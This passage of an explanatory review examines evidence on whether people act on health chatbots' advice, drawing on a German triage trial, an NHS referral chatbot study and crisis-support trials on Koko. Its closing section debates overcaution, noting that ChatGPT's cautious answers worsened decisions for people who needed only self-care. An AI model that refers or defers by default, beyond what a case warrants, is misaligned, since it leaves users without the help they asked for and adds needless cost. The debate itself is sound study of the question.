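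A scoping review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found that experiments on following a chatbot's advice and on trust in doctors who use AI mostly measured what people said they would do, and seldom whether they followed advice or sought care. One exception is a study by Cotte and colleagues, which looked at both intentions and actual care after people used an AI symptom checker. In a summary for the website 2 Minute Medicine, Xi (2026) reports that the symptom checker reduced uncertainty and encouraged more appropriate use of services.

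In the German triage trial, Kopka and colleagues directly measured how people respond to right and wrong advice about where to seek care, though the cases were imaginary. When participants had chosen the wrong level of care and the symptom checker Ada recommended the right one, they corrected their answer in 63 of 170 cases (37%). When they had been right and Ada was wrong, they abandoned the right answer in 8 of 29 cases (28%). Participants therefore didn't follow most of the good advice, and they were only a little more responsive to it than to bad advice, although 29 cases is too few to be sure of the difference.

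### A chatbot on the NHS website

The largest body of evidence on real behaviour is about chatbots that make it easier to ask for help. In England, people with anxiety or depression can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, a free service. In *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (2023) studied a chatbot called Limbic Access. It opens automatically on a local service's website, asks about symptoms and collects the details needed for a referral.

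Researchers compared 14 services that introduced the chatbot with 14 similar ones that kept an online form. For each matched pair, they counted referrals over the same dates, in the three months before the chatbot's launch and in a three-month period after it. Referrals rose by 15% in the services with the chatbot and by 6% in the others. The NHS was trying to widen access everywhere, so referrals would probably have risen by about 6% without the chatbot, which leaves about 9 percentage points as its estimated effect.

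Counts from the published version of the study suggest the gap may be slightly larger. The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* gives 30,690 referrals to the chatbot services before and 36,070 after, an increase of 17.5%. The published figure of 15% may have come from dividing the increase by the later total instead of the earlier one. Depending on which percentage is right, the chatbot services received roughly 2,800 to 3,500 more referrals in three months than they would have if they had grown at the same rate as the other services.

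This design is much better than a simple before-and-after count, but the researchers didn't assign the chatbot at random. Services that bought it may also have been keener to attract patients in other ways. Habicht and colleagues reply that the launch wasn't part of any wider digital programme and that the rise closely followed it. Their statistical test also treated every patient as a separate observation, although services, not patients, adopted the chatbot. With only 14 services in each group, one or two fast-growing ones could account for much of the gap. All of the researchers work for or consult for Limbic, the company that makes the chatbot.

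The increase was larger among some groups that often have trouble getting treatment. Sin (2024), in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, gives the published figures as 29% for people from ethnic minorities and 179% for non-binary people, though the second probably starts from a small number of referrals. Some users wrote that they were glad not to have to talk to a person, which fits the common belief that people find it easier to admit a problem to a chatbot. The experiments on "judgmental" chatbots had called that belief into question, and Sin points out that the online form didn't involve a person either. The comments mentioned convenience most often, and a chatbot window that opens by itself is easier to find than a form several clicks away.

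Sin's larger question is what happened to the extra patients. Waiting times and the number of assessments didn't get noticeably worse, which is encouraging, but more referrals help only if people then get treatment that works.

The study shows that a chatbot can get more people to take a real step towards care. Everyone who used it had already gone to a therapy service's website, so the study doesn't show that people follow a chatbot's judgement about whether they need care.

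### Asking people why they won't call

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes a trial with people who hadn't been looking for professional help. It took place on Koko, an app where users help one another cope with stressful situations. Software and human moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or self-injury. All of them saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem.

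Half of the app's users, whom the researchers had picked at random when they signed up, then got something extra. The app asked how likely they were to use the services. Only 21.8% answered "very likely". The app asked the rest what was holding them back and offered a short reply to each reason. The most common reasons were:

- "I just want to chat" (53.1%)
- not wanting the police to come (42.5%)
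- thoughts that felt too intense (30.7%)
- distrust of professionals (19.7%)
- having no phone (13.7%)

Someone who was afraid of the police, for example, could read that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

In a follow-up an average of about 11 hours later, 48.9% of respondents in this group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of those who had only seen the list. Only 41% of people responded. If none of the others had used a service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%. The extra messages, a few sentences of automated text, led one more person to use a service for every 11 who received them based on the first pair of figures, or for every 23 based on the second.

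The trial doesn't show which part worked. The question "how likely are you to try this?" may itself have prompted some people to act. The outcome was also self-reported, and one of the researchers co-founded Koko. The messages came from a scripted bot in 2017, so a modern chatbot that can respond to each person's worries might do better, or might say something worse.

People's stated intentions only roughly predicted what they reported doing. Of those who said they were very likely to use a service, 69.0% reported using one. Of the less willing people, all of whom the app had invited to read its messages, 43.3% also reported using one. An experiment that measured only intentions would have missed most of this second group.

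A link on its own often isn't enough. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) report in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* that about 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on a Dutch helpline's website. About 70% score high for severity, but fewer than 10% go to the page about contacting the helpline. They ran a randomised trial of a short intervention much like Koko's. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, ran a similar trial on social media, where many platforms automatically show a hotline when someone searches for a word such as "suicide".

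These trials suggest another weakness of the crisis banner in ChatGPT Health. Even if the banner appeared every time it should, many people would still need a reason to use it. The most common objection on Koko was that people wanted to keep chatting, and a chatbot is unusually good at satisfying that wish.

### The arguments for and against caution

People who favour cautious deferral argue that underestimating urgency does more harm than overestimating it. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that underestimating it can delay or prevent life-saving treatment, while overestimating it mainly uses up healthcare resources. They want evidence that such tools are safe in emergencies before the public gets them. The AAFP distinguishes deciding how urgently a patient needs care from tasks chatbots can help with, such as explaining jargon, summarising test results or preparing questions for an appointment.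 On this view, an AI that can't reliably tell a migraine from a brain bleed should refer patients with either condition to a professional who can.

One argument against telling everyone to see a professional is that it doesn't help some of the people who ask. *The potential of virtual triage AI to improve early detection* acknowledges that some users of symptom checkers want to avoid the time and expense of a visit or to hear that their symptoms are probably harmless. The advice can also make their decisions worse, as ChatGPT's cautious answers did for people in the German trial who needed only self-care. An unnecessary visit may cost someone without insurance hundreds of dollars, and after a few such visits they may start to ignore the advice.

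The argument about harm is convincing for a weak AI. If a system can't tell urgent cases from the rest, it can only choose between referring too many people and missing too many, and it should refer too many. As systems get better at telling cases apart, the argument justifies less deferral to professionals. It also applies to some symptoms far more than others, so a developer could reasonably make an AI quick to refer people with chest pain and slow to refer people with a sore throat.

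An AI can also protect people it doesn't refer by telling them which new symptoms should make them seek care. If the man's headache had seemed harmless, a chatbot could still have told him to go to hospital at once if he developed a stiff neck, confusion or weakness on one side. Suppose the selective AI in the example did this for everyone it didn't refer, and half of the 10 people it missed noticed new symptoms and sought care. It would then miss five urgent cases, only three more than the cautious AI, although some of the people who sought care might do so later than they should have.
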